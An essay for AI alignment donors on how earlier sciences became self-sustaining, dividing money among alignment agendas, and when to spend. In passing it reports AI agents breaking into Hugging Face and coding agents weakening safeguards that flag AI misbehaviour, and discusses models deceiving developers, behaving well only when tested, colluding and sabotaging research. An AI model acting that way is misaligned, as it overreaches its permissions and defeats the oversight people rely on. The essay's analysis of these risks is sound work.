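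Eight of the ten fields became self-sustaining, in a median of 18 years from the first deliberate work on the technology. Genetic circuits took 5 years, meat grown from cells took 63, and the other six took 16, 16, 17, 19, 26 and 26. Molecular nanotechnology and a programme to repair the damage of ageing had not become self-sustaining, after 31 years in one case and 40 in the other.

Leaving those two out makes the typical wait look shorter than it was. Snodin therefore also used a standard method that counts the years an unfinished field has already gone without success, which gave a mean of 31 years. That mean depends heavily on cultured meat. After year 40 it is the only field left in the data, so the method in effect treats any field still unfinished as succeeding by year 63. The period after year 26 contributes about 11 of the 31 years.

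All eight successful fields had at least $1 million a year (in 1990 dollars) from funders who accepted a real chance of failure. Some had it for more than ten years before they became self-sustaining. The two unsuccessful fields also had such funding for a decade or more, so patient funding does not seem to be enough. Both lacked an early prototype and faced opposition from mainstream scientists. Muehlhauser, in a 2017 study for Open Philanthropy, noticed similar hostility around nanotechnology, but nanotechnology is already one of the cases here, so his study adds little independent support. Success did not require famous advocates, international competition or public fascination.

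The histories also show the risk of donors leaving too early. Work on RNA vaccines stalled in the mid-1990s because the injections had deadly side effects in animals, and most funders thought it was a dead end. Two scientists spent about ten years solving the problem, and a donor who required progress every five years would have dropped them.

Snodin and Kinniment usually spent 10 to 20 hours on a field, mostly with Wikipedia and web searches. Snodin acknowledges that the same person judged both the factors and the date of independence, and may have favoured years when several factors changed together. The link between the number of factors present and a field's independence held up fairly well when he dropped three fields at random or shifted the dates by a few years. But he and Kinniment chose fields they knew or could easily read about, and he says the data cannot establish causes.

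The dates themselves are debatable. In *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining*, Snodin and Kinniment date AI's independence to 1956 because the Dartmouth workshop united its researchers. McCarthy's own account of the workshop suggests that date is early. Snodin and Kinniment's AI data stop in 1974, and Snodin acknowledges that the field may have lost its independence before 2000.

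The median is even harder to apply to alignment. Counting from Open Philanthropy's first AI safety grant in 2015 gives 2033, but counting from the founding of MIRI in 2000 gives 2018. The study also favoured university research. According to *Overview*, the pair's guide to their data, they dropped reusable spaceflight because most of its development happened elsewhere, and much alignment research now happens inside companies. Independence is also only a form of growth, and eugenics in the 1920s might well have passed the test for it.

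### How alignment differs from the earlier sciences

The historical case for patience is weaker for AI alignment, which may have a deadline. On average, Beadle's laureates received Rockefeller money more than nineteen years before their prizes, and only one of Snodin's ten fields became self-sustaining within ten years. If transformative AI is ten years away, a donor as patient as Weaver may fund excellent work that arrives too late. AI agents may shorten these lags, but the size of that effect cannot be estimated from the older cases.

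AI companies have far larger budgets than alignment donors, but their conflict of interest weakens the lesson about handing a field over. Weaver could leave molecular biology to government agencies because they had no reason to favor a wrong result. An AI company that takes over alignment research will be checking products it wants to sell. A donor may therefore need to stay to keep some of the research independent, even when the field has plenty of money. The companies' salaries also weaken the lesson about paid careers, since a fellowship may train someone who then leaves for a company. That person may still do useful safety work there, but will find it harder to publish unfavorable findings about their employer.

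Alignment results can also make AI more capable, as training on human preferences did, which weakens the advice to fund tools that anyone can use. Biologists lost nothing when the ultracentrifuge spread to other laboratories, but a method for controlling a model can also help a company sell it. Suppose a grant brings a reliable safety technique forward by six months and dangerous systems forward by nine. The world then has three months less to prepare, even though the grant produced real knowledge and had a counterfactual impact. Alignment donors therefore have to ask what else a result will speed up, which Weaver seldom had to do.

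Finally, donors may not be able to tell whether alignment work has succeeded before people need to rely on it, which weakens the lesson that donors should follow early results. Pincus could count pregnancies, and the Guggenheims could see whether an aeroplane stalled. But a safe model may get the same scores as one that behaves well only when it suspects a test. Early prototypes preceded independence in all eight of Snodin's successful fields, but a prototype is less reassuring when it might have a hidden fault. The pill is the closest precedent, but doctors could still find the clots after its approval, and manufacturers could lower the dose. Developers of a very capable AI system might not get a second attempt. Some faults appear early, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but a donor cannot tell from these how many remain hidden.

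## Dividing money among alignment agendas

Alignment donors get conflicting advice about how many agendas to back. In May 2026 Eric Gilliam, who writes the newsletter FreakTakes, urged the new AI philanthropists to copy Warren Weaver by making a few large bets and putting a trusted person in charge of each for many years. Weaver feared that his funds would "lose significance through scattering", and Gilliam thinks concentrated grants achieve more together than they would separately. Others advising the same donors want the money spread over approaches that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. They argue that when money is plentiful, a donor's worst mistake is to miss a good idea because it looked strange.

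The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Gilliam was writing about science in general, for donors with about $5 billion a year who could employ several program officers like Weaver. Each officer would concentrate their grants, but the donor would still have something like a diversified portfolio. The two sides mainly disagree about how much money an agenda needs before it produces anything, and how soon extra money stops helping.

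### How returns change with scale

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher imagined a community of chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can take X-ray photographs or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that X-rays are more likely to work, so they all use X-rays. If X-rays fail on this molecule, nobody finds the structure.

Kitcher first supposes that each extra chemist adds less than the one before. He writes a method's chance of success with n people as p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is its chance with unlimited effort and k is how quickly the chance rises as people join. He also assumes that the two methods can't both work. With 100 chemists, k = 0.05, and a p of 0.6 for X-rays and 0.3 for models, the best division puts 57 chemists on X-rays and 43 on models. That gives an 83% chance of success, compared with 60% if everyone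 uses X-rays. With fewer than about 15 chemists, though, all should use X-rays, because even the last one adds more to the chance of success there than on models.

In his other case, a method needs a critical mass. Extra people achieve little at first, then a lot, then little again once the method has all the people it can use. Whether the chemists should divide depends on how many of them one method can use. If it can use less than half, they can fully staff both methods and should divide. If it can use all of them, they should all work on the better method. Between these limits, dividing is still best if the methods are about equally promising.

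Whether Gilliam's advice suits a donor therefore depends on the size of the donor's budget. An agenda that needs $20 million a year to work well could be the right place for the whole budget of a donor with $10 million, but not for all of Coefficient Giving's expected $1 billion.

There is little evidence on how returns actually change as funding grows. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015) predicted that in a field with many unrelated problems, returns grow with the logarithm of the money, so each doubling of the budget adds the same amount. One reason to expect this is that researchers solve the cheap problems first. He found support in data on drug approvals and past scientific progress, among other things. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, made a rougher guess in *Worldview Diversification* that ten times as much money in one cause might do only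 twice as much good. Interpretability contains many separate problems, so logarithmic returns are plausible there, but a plan to build a new kind of AI system from scratch might produce nothing until somebody has paid for most of it.

### Three agendas and two funders

Suppose a donor has 100 units of money to divide among three agendas, whose results take 2, 5 and 12 years. The results are worth 1, 2 and 4 if they arrive before transformative AI, and nothing if they arrive later (all of these numbers are invented). With logarithmic returns, the next unit given to an agenda is worth the agenda's value times its chance of being in time, divided by the money it already has. The donor should divide the money so that the next unit is worth the same in every agenda, which happens when each agenda's share is proportional to its value times its chance of being in time.

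A funder with short timelines gives the agendas chances of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.05. Multiplying these by the agendas' values of 1, 2 and 4 gives 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, so this funder gives them 54, 31 and 15 percent of the money. A funder with long timelines gives them chances of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.7. The products are then 1.0, 1.8 and 2.8, so this funder gives them 18, 32 and 50 percent.

If the two funders pool their money, they could average their probabilities and divide the budget accordingly, or each could decide how to divide half of the budget. These two compromises lead to different grants. The last two columns of the table show how much of the budget each funder would give up to have the rest divided its own way.

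| Who decides | 2-year agenda | 5-year agenda | 12-year agenda | Loss, by the short-timelines funder's beliefs | Loss, by the long-timelines funder's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-timelines funder | 54 | 31 | 15 | none | 33% |
| Long-timelines funder | 18 | 32 | 50 | 33% | none |
| Both, averaging beliefs | 25 | 32 | 43 | 22% | 1% |
| Both, averaging budgets | 36 | 31 | 33 | 9% | 9% |

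The results differ because the long-timelines funder expects money to do much more good. That funder's three products add up to 5.6, while the other's add up to 1.3. Averaging the funders' budgets gives each view equal influence, but averaging their beliefs weights each view by its total, so the long-timelines view gets 81% of the influence (5.6 out of 6.9).

A single foundation that gives the two views equal odds should average the beliefs. If timelines are short, most of the research will be too late however the foundation divides the money, so it should give more weight to the long-timelines case, where its choice matters more. But this assumes that a timely result is equally valuable in both cases. If short timelines made each timely result about 4.3 times as valuable, perhaps because fewer other people would have had time to solve the problem, both methods would give the same answer.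 Two independent foundations have less reason to average their beliefs, because the short-timelines funder would be accepting a division it considers as bad as throwing away 22% of the money.

The choice of method matters little for the foundation with equal odds. Averaging budgets when it should have averaged beliefs costs it the equivalent of about 3.5% of its money, and giving each agenda a third costs less than 3%. It loses more if it follows one view alone and the other is right.

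Assuming logarithmic returns makes spreading money across agendas look somewhat better than it is, because the first dollar to any agenda is then infinitely valuable, so every agenda always gets some money. Under a less extreme curve that fits Good Ventures' guess, the short-timelines funder would split the money 62%, 28% and 10%.

### Constant returns and minimum scale

With constant returns, each unit of money does as much good as the one before, so all the money should go to one agenda. The short-timelines funder would choose the 2-year agenda, and the long-timelines funder the 12-year one. The 12-year agenda is also best under averaged beliefs, with a product of 1.5, compared with 1.1 for the 5-year agenda and 0.85 for the 2-year one. Constant returns are a fair approximation for small donors, since a gift of $50,000 barely changes a large agenda's funding. A small donor can therefore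 reasonably give everything to one agenda, and funding will still be well spread across the field if such donors choose different ones.

The best division changes again if agendas have a minimum useful scale. Suppose that an agenda produces nothing with less than 40 units. Four grants of 25 would then be worthless, but two grants of 50 could both work. Averaging the two funders' budgets would also fail, because the agendas would get 36, 31 and 33. Either funder's own division, shown in the table's first two rows, would do better because it gets one agenda past the minimum.

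This is the best argument for concentrated bets, but it applies to an agenda's total funding, whoever provides it. A grant of 25 is enough for an agenda that already has 15 from other donors. Alignment projects also seem to start at very different scales, from $250,000 for MATS to $160 million for Resolution. Even if every agenda needed as much as Resolution, $1 billion would pay for six. A donor with that much is more likely to run short of people who could lead six such groups than of money. The minimum matters more to donors with a few million dollars, who can avoid the problem by asking what other funders have already promised.

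### Funders who disagree

The simplest response to disagreement is for funders to judge separately and spend their own money. They don't have to settle the disagreement, and one funder's mistake doesn't spread to the whole field. But an agenda that both funders like can end up underfunded. In the example with logarithmic returns, each funder would give the 5-year agenda just under a third of the total if it controlled all the money. If each controls 50 units and takes account of what the other is paying for, the short-timelines funder gives 41 to the 2-year agenda and 9 to the 5-year one, while the long-timelines funder gives 36 to the 12-year agenda and 14 to the 5-year one. The 5-year agenda gets only 23 in total. Both funders consider this worse than a split they could have agreed in advance, with 36 for the 2-year agenda, 31 for the 5-year one and 33 for the 12-year one. Cost-sharing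 platforms such as Lightcone Commons are most useful for agendas like the 5-year one.

Coefficient Giving divides money between views inside one organisation, a policy called worldview diversification. Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) gives the example of chickens, which some people think have essentially no moral significance compared with humans and others think matter at least 1% to 10% as much. The current version of the policy, also titled *Worldview Diversification*, names four worldviews, which favour global health, scientific progress, animals and the prevention of catastrophes. Coefficient Giving gives each a share that depends on how credible it seems overall, without converting everything to one scale.

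Coefficient Giving acknowledges that the policy has a drawback. A donor can't go bankrupt the way an investor can, so it has less reason to hedge, and if one worldview were clearly better, that worldview should get all the money. Coefficient's main reply is that people who disagree about values may have no neutral way to settle the disagreement. It adds that each worldview has a limited number of excellent opportunities, and that working in several areas makes it easier to change course.

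Most alignment spending falls within the worldview concerned with catastrophes, so the policy does not determine how to divide money among alignment agendas. The argument from values is also weak here, because funders with short and long timelines want the same outcome and disagree about a date, so they can compare agendas on a common scale. Diminishing returns and the value of keeping options open are still reasons to split the money, but they are weaker if one agenda is clearly better at the margin.

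Fixed shares can also leave every worldview worse off than a different split would, as Sempere (2023) shows in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*. Suppose that returns are constant and the 5-year agenda is worth 2.4 instead of 2. If each funder controls 50 units, the short-timelines funder will spend them on the 2-year agenda and the long-timelines funder on the 12-year agenda. The short-timelines funder values the combined result at 45 and the long-timelines funder at 190. If they put all 100 units into the 5-year agenda, which is neither's favourite, they would value the result at 48 and 216. Letting worldviews trade would fix this, but Sempere regards such trading as a hack that hides a deeper problem with the approach.

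Other approaches centre on trading. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) explores one in which a person imagines an agent for each moral theory, gives each agent money in proportion to the person's confidence in that theory, and does what the agents would agree on. Plant notes that Hilary Greaves and Cotton-Barratt had tentatively judged this inferior to maximising expected value across the theories. Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool* lets users try several procedures on the same set of worldviews. This is a useful check, because a grant that only one procedure supports depends on a choice of procedure that few donors could defend.

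The kind of disagreement between funders often matters more. In *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*, Ngo recommends working out a policy for each worldview and then combining the policies, for example by giving each a share of the budget. One reply called this "totally the wrong direction", because most worldviews include strong claims about only a few things, so people can usually merge them. Each position seems right for some cases. Two funders who agree on what each agenda is worth, and disagree only about when AI will arrive, can merge their beliefs fairly easily. A theorist and an experimenter who disagree about what counts as progress can't reach a shared answer by averaging their views, so separate budgets suit them better.

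### Leaving the division to researchers

A donor might hope to avoid the problem by funding good people and letting them spread out. Kitcher found that ambition alone could produce much of this spread. Suppose that each of his 100 chemists only wants to win a prize for finding the structure, and that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. When too many chemists use X-rays, some can improve their chances by switching to models. In the example above, about 72 end up using X-rays and 28 using models, which gives an 81% chance of success, almost as good as the best possible 83%. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens argued that science's habit of giving all the credit to whoever is first is especially good at dividing researchers efficiently.

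Selfish chemists do worse when a method needs a critical mass, because the first to switch to it gains nothing. Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors can solve this by moving whole teams at once. A donor who pays for an entire group does the same. This is a good reason to give some trusted people large budgets, as Gilliam recommends, even in a field that should pursue many agendas.

The main criticism is that researchers know too little for such models to work. *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (Muldoon and Weisberg, 2011) simulated 500 scientists choosing between an easy project and a hard one. The scientists divided well between the projects when each could see what everyone else was doing. If they could see only nearby colleagues, too many chose the easy project, and with a small enough view all of them did. When the scientists could see everyone but disagreed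 about how hard the projects were, between 1% and 12% chose wrongly, mostly by joining the easier project. In a group of only 50, about 17% made the opposite mistake and joined the harder one.

Ignorance of what others were doing therefore caused much more trouble than disagreement did. If funders are at all like these scientists, publishing grants promptly would be an easy way to improve the division of money. Muldoon and Weisberg also object that a method's "chance of success" is a guess, since a theory such as phlogiston never had any chance of being right. Real funders would likewise have to guess the values invented for the example of the three agendas, and would often disagree about them.

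*Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that rewarding scientists for being first also discourages them from repeating each other's experiments, so a community could divide its effort well and still rely on false results. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that institutions inside and outside science, not just researchers, can divide the work. Donors already do this in alignment, where a few of them pay for much of the independent work.

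A field also risks abandoning a good idea too soon. The philosopher Kevin Zollman uses the history of stomach ulcers as an example. In the early twentieth century, researchers took both excess acid and bacteria seriously as possible causes. In 1954 an American gastroenterologist named Palmer examined samples from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach. He had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly, but his study persuaded most researchers to drop the bacterial theory for about twenty years. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall eventually showed that bacteria cause most ulcers, and they won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

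In Zollman's computer model, scientists use whichever method looks best so far and learn from the results they can see. Communities that share fewer results reach the right answer more often, because one misleading study doesn't persuade everybody at once. Stubbornness has a similar effect. But a community of stubborn scientists who share few results may never agree, so Zollman concludes that variety in the methods scientists use is valuable only for a time.

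Sarita Rosenstock and two colleagues replied in 2017 that sharing less helps mainly when a problem is hard, and that it slows everyone down. This objection is especially serious for a field that may have a deadline. A donor can get most of the benefit without the secrecy by paying a few groups to continue with an unpopular agenda while everyone publishes. For example, the interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both turned away from the ambitious version of their work, so an outside donor could fund one or two groups to continue it. But the benefits of such variety are limited. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* points out that scientists who judge success by different criteria will explore more widely but learn less from each other, because each may have no use for the others' methods, as is the case with some alignment agendas.

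### Agendas that fail together

Backing many agendas protects a donor only if the agendas are unlikely to fail together. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safety techniques, each with a 10% chance of failing and each enough on its own to prevent disaster. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if the techniques always fail together.

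Reality is probably somewhere in between, and even a modest shared cause of failure removes most of the benefit. Suppose each technique has a 10% chance of failing. This includes a 5% chance that models learn to deceive their developers in a way that defeats every technique, and the remaining failures are independent. Using two techniques together would then leave a 5.3% chance of disaster, and using ten would leave 5.0%. A grant that cut the shared risk from 5% to 4% would reduce the chance of disaster more than adding those eight techniques.

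Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven ways they might fail, such as early deception by the model, collusion between AI systems and sudden jumps in capability. The three that fit most easily into current practice are training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. These three share nearly all their weaknesses, so a donor who funded all of them would gain little diversification.

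Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and adjust the internal patterns that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai think that debate could expose a deceptive model but is vulnerable to collusion, while representation engineering is less vulnerable to collusion but also less able to expose deception. Of the seven weaknesses, the two techniques clearly share only the risk that a model might behave well in training and badly elsewhere.

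These ratings are two researchers' judgements, which they call exploratory and highly uncertain, and some are inconsistent. In their summary, they treat iterated amplification, in which a person breaks hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems to learn from, as safe from deception and collusion, but in their discussion they say it may be prone to both. They also leave out monitoring and other forms of AI control, though they consider these methods promising because they work so differently. The exercise is still useful, and a foundation could repeat it with its own grants by asking what single discovery would make several of them worthless.

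Low correlation with other agendas isn't enough to justify a grant, since an agenda that has nothing to do with alignment would also meet that test. Donors should also want a plausible account of how the work would help if the popular agendas failed. This requirement probably rules out many strange ideas, but fewer than a vote among supporters of the popular agendas would.

Funders can agree more easily on work that helps in many scenarios. In Dung and Mai's comparison, six of the seven techniques depend on models carrying good behaviour from training into new situations. Research on why models often fail to do this would therefore help supporters of nearly every agenda, as would better tests for deception. In the example of the three agendas, both funders would give the 5-year agenda about a third of the money, and either way of averaging them gives about the same share. Funders who disagree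 about timelines could jointly fund that kind of work now and argue only about the other two-thirds.

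## Spending now or later when timelines are disputed

A donor with $10 million for alignment can grant it this year, or invest it and grant a larger sum later. In 1934, Hopkins worried that disaster might arrive before slow research produced results. The same worry applies to money a donor is saving. But later donors may know more about which research works, and AI may let them buy more of it with each dollar.

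### The cost of a year's delay

Waiting a year to spend does more good only if three numbers multiply to more than one: the investment's growth factor, the chance that the money will still be in time, and next year's marginal return (the good that an extra dollar does) relative to this year's. Suppose investments grow by 7%, there is a 15% chance each year that the deadline passes, and new donors cut the marginal return by 20%. The product is 1.07 × 0.85 × 0.80, or about 0.73, so a dollar held for a year does about 73% as much good as a dollar granted today.

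If returns are logarithmic, the field's total funding only has to rise by 25% for the marginal return to fall by 20%. Rough estimates for the eight main funders add up to about $540 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026, which would cut the marginal return by 70%. That probably overstates the fall, because the field can now use more money well, but the share listings that Stan describes could bring in much more funding.

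Timelines affect the second number. In the example of the three agendas, the short-timelines funder gave results two years away a 70% chance of being in time, and results five years away a 20% chance. If the chance falls by the same proportion each year in between, delaying a two-year project by a year leaves it with 66% of its original chance, compared with 97% for the long-timelines funder. Multiplying these figures by 7% growth, with no change in marginal return, gives 0.70 and 1.03, so the first funder should spend and the second should wait, but only by a small margin. If the marginal return falls by even 4%, both should spend. When a lot of new money is on its way, the two funders can therefore agree on this year's budget despite their different timelines.

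The rule overstates the value of waiting if a donor's savings are in AI shares, because the shares do best when the money is most likely to be too late. Suppose AI is equally likely to advance quickly or stall. If it advances quickly, the shares gain 40% and the money has a 70% chance of being in time. If it stalls, the shares lose 26% and the money is certain to be in time. Average growth is still 7% and the average chance is still 85%, but multiplying the growth factor by the chance in each case and then averaging gives 0.86, instead of the 0.91 from multiplying the two averages.

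### Early arguments about timing

Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, asked which work on threats to humanity's survival should come first. People can aim their work better when a danger is close, which favours waiting. But starting early lets people set a field's course before it has momentum, and gives early recruits time to improve their skills and bring in others. Some research also has what Ord calls serial depth: each step depends on the one before, so adding people at the end can't make up for a late start. Ord concluded that over the next decade people should put more effort into course-setting, self-improvement and growth. That decade ended in 2024, and alignment donors have since spent heavily on growth, so his argument now supports direct research more strongly than it did in 2014.

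In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) compared work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years away. He wrote that almost everyone thought AI was much more likely to arrive in the later period. He argued that work aimed at the earlier period could still be worth more, because fewer people would have had time to work on the problem, so each contribution would count for more.

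One model for dividing work between early and late AI multiplies three ratios. The median guesses of researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as late AI, that present work would be 1.5 times as relevant to early AI as to late AI, and that the late problem would eventually receive ten times as much work as the early one. The product is 3.3, so extra work on early AI was worth about three times as much as extra work on late AI. A second model, in which work done today attracts more work later, gives 0.66, which favours work on late AI. The guesses varied widely, and those for the ratio of future work ranged from 1.4 to 30.

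The first ratio is the most clearly out of date. If early and late AI are now equally likely, the models give 15 and 3, and both favour work on early AI. The true figures are probably lower, because far more people now work on current systems than in 2015. But a foundation that leans towards long timelines because its money can do more there should take the argument seriously. In the three-agenda example, a timely result had to be about 4.3 times as valuable under short timelines as under long ones to cancel that lean, and a tenfold difference in total work would more than cancel it.

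### Cook and Corlouer's spending schedules

Advocates of patient philanthropy want some donors to invest for decades so that they can give much more later. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, a recent defence of the idea, concedes that there is "no simple model or empirical finding" for how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time.

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) uses a complicated model in which a single funder controls all the money and divides it between research and influence over AI developers. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so a little preparation achieves almost nothing, more achieves a lot, and the gains then tail off. A computer searches for the spending schedule that gives the best overall chance. The table shows the approximate share of its capital that the funder should have spent each year from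 2022 to 2030.

| Difficulty of making AI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% to 6.5% |

Cook and Corlouer put actual spending at 3% or less. Timelines matter most when the problem is hard, because a funder who expects AI late can then save until it has enough money to reach the steep part of the curve, while one who expects AI soon has no time to save. Usually, though, the best schedule was only 5% to 15% better than spending each year's investment gains.

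Some of the model's inputs were out of date within weeks. Cook and Corlouer published it on 24 October 2022 and counted $17 billion from Sam Bankman-Fried, more than half of the $32.3 billion they thought effective altruists had. His company FTX collapsed the next month. Cook and Corlouer also assumed that capital would grow in proportion to what funders already held, at 20% a year at first and slowing to 8.5%. Much of the new money is instead coming from new donors, who will arrive whether or not today's funders save. The model's starting sum for AI was $4 billion, and Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more than a quarter of that in 2026.

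Cook and Corlouer thought the biggest weakness of their model was how it handles research that other people pay for. This matters more now that AI companies do so much of it. At OpenAI, work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), partly because of the Hugging Face attack. The model also treats alignment research and AI capabilities as independent, though Cook and Corlouer did not expect this to make much difference. It has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook admits he spent only five minutes on some of them. The percentages therefore deserve little trust, but the advice to spend faster than the money grows still held when they assumed slower growth.

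### Patient and impatient funders

Cook and Corlouer's single funder doesn't have to consider what other funders will do. Trammell pointed out in *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020) that a real donor must also consider how their spending affects other funders' schedules. In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (2021), he found that funders who differ in patience tend to spend at different times. In the simplest cases, the impatient funders provide all the funding at first, and then the patient ones take over completely.

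Alignment funders differ mainly in their beliefs about the deadline, but the effect is similar. Suppose two funders each have 50 units to spend now or in five years, with logarithmic returns. The short-timelines funder thinks money spent in five years has a 30% chance of being in time, and wants the two together to spend 77 now and save 23. The long-timelines funder thinks the chance is 90%, and wants them to spend 53 and save 47. The short-timelines funder therefore spends all 50 now. The long-timelines funder spends 3 and saves 47, which produces its preferred split.

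If the short-timelines funder had 70 of the 100 units, it could spend them all now, and the other funder could save only the remaining 30. Trammell calls this a "first-mover advantage" for the less patient side. Real funders don't adjust to each other this neatly, but they should at least find out how much others are saving. A funder with short timelines has little reason to keep a reserve if a patient funder already has a large one.

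### Whether AI will make later money more useful

In the example with a product of 0.73, waiting a year would match spending now if a dollar bought 37% more alignment research next year for some other reason. AI agents are the obvious candidate for such a gain. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how well the company's agents do research. The agents finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help in October, up from 23% in March. EconoTimes notes that researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegated, so the agents may have improved less than these figures suggest.

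METR, an independent evaluator, spent 11 weeks studying the same question at Anthropic. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports METR's main estimate, that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The 1.9 figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other laboratories' models. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

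Suppose agents can do half the work in an alignment project, and the price of that half falls by 50% in a year. The project then costs 25% less, so a dollar buys 33% more research and the product rises from 0.73 to 0.97. If agents can do 60% of the work, the product rises to 1.04, and waiting becomes slightly better than spending now. The decision could therefore depend on the share of alignment work that agents can do, which nobody has measured.

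But faster AI research also brings the deadline closer. If a year of progress now carries two years' worth of the old risk, the chance that the money arrives in time falls from 85% to 72%. To justify waiting, a dollar would then have to buy 62% more research next year, instead of 37% more. The case for waiting depends on whether AI speeds up alignment more than it speeds up everything else. In its September report on research acceleration, OpenAI wrote that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace".

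People draw opposite conclusions from this evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan responds to such forecasts by arguing that handing tasks to AI is not the same as making faster progress. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, he says, but they have released products only moderately faster. There may be little time left to use the savings if Mowshowitz is right. Funders will have more time if Narayanan is right, but the savings will buy less extra research than the figures for agents suggest.

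AI could also help with the field's shortage of people, since a donor can rent agents without persuading anyone to change jobs. Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026) discusses why donors might spend on AI labour while AI is rapidly improving itself. This would be expensive. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, which would come to about $600,000 over 250 working days.

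Donors can give money now and still benefit from better AI agents later. A group that gets a three-year grant today can spend part of it on the AI agents available in 2028, provided that the grant lets it move money from salaries to computing. Much of the argument for waiting therefore supports flexible grants instead.

### What later money cannot buy

When OpenAI needed outside investigators in July 2026, no amount of money could have created a team with Redwood's experience that month. Researchers need time to train and to earn companies' trust, and the same people would have to direct and check AI researchers later.

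AI-written research is especially hard to check in alignment. OpenAI's staff still complain of "AI slop" and poor research judgement, The Rundown AI reports, and the company withdrew three AI-written mathematics manuscripts in October after finding a sign error. Mathematicians have much firmer tests than alignment researchers do. An AI might also do the work badly on purpose. In October OpenAI disclosed that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI. A donor who plans to buy alignment research from AI later should pay now for tests of whether that research is any good.

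Some people expect the most important alignment research to happen very late. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, describes a plan in which safety-minded companies use a lead of perhaps a few months to study alignment with nearly superintelligent AIs. He calls this dangerous, but finds it hard to think of a better plan if governments can't agree on a pause. Donors' savings might be of little use then, because the companies would control both the models and the computers. Donors could do more by training the people who will do this research.

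The crash that Chen asked about would be another reason to have trained people already in place. A model of computing power instead of money also supports starting early. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) simulated a laboratory that diverts computing power from its customers to safety research, diverting more in the early years. In the simulation, this cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% under pessimistic assumptions and from 25% to 14% under milder ones. These figures depend on invented inputs, and a laboratory can redirect computers much faster than a donor can build a team.

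### Staged grants and reserves

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody should be sure when AI will transform the world, and that this uncertainty should shape the field's whole portfolio. Donors can keep some decisions open, for example by staging grants. A donor pays for the first part of a project and decides whether to fund the rest at a renewal point, when they will know more about the work and about AI timelines.

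How much a midpoint review helps a donor depends on its accuracy. Suppose a group needs $1 million a year for four years and has a 40% chance of producing something valuable. The donor could promise all $4 million at the start, or review the work after two years before deciding whether to fund the rest. If the review drops one in ten good groups and renews one in ten bad ones, the average cost falls to $2.84 million and the chance of success to 36%, which is 27% more success per dollar. If it drops a quarter of the good groups and renews a third of the bad ones, the average cost and the chance of success both fall by 25%, so success per dollar doesn't change. In the least mature parts of alignment, reviews may well be that inaccurate.

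The donor's flexibility also creates problems for grantees. A researcher with only two years of guaranteed funding may turn down a slow project, and a group may struggle to sign a lease or hire someone who has a secure offer from an AI company. A donor can promise a wind-down payment, as HHMI does. In the example with the good review, a full year's wind-down would reduce the gain from 27% to about 5%, while six months would leave about 15%. Six months looks like a fair compromise for many groups, though people who have moved countries for a job may need longer.

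A reserve keeps more options open than a staged grant, but the money does no good until it is spent. In the example with a product of 0.73, suppose there is a 20% chance each year of an emergency or an exceptional opportunity. Holding a dollar for it makes sense only if the dollar would then do almost three times as much good as usual. A crash in AI shares could create such an opportunity, provided the reserve was held in safer assets.

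Cook and Corlouer also modelled a "fire alarm", a clear sign that AI is about to arrive. If 10% of the money could be spent in the six months after the alarm, their measure of success was 36% higher than with no alarm. But the prospect of an alarm also raised the best rate of spending beforehand, so it is a weak reason to save most of the money. It does give the donor good reason to agree in advance who can release the reserve, what would count as an alarm, and which groups could use the money within weeks. The donor should also set dates for reconsidering the reserve, but should not promise to empty it by a fixed day, because the Guggenheims' closing date left them rushing out large grants in their fund's last months.
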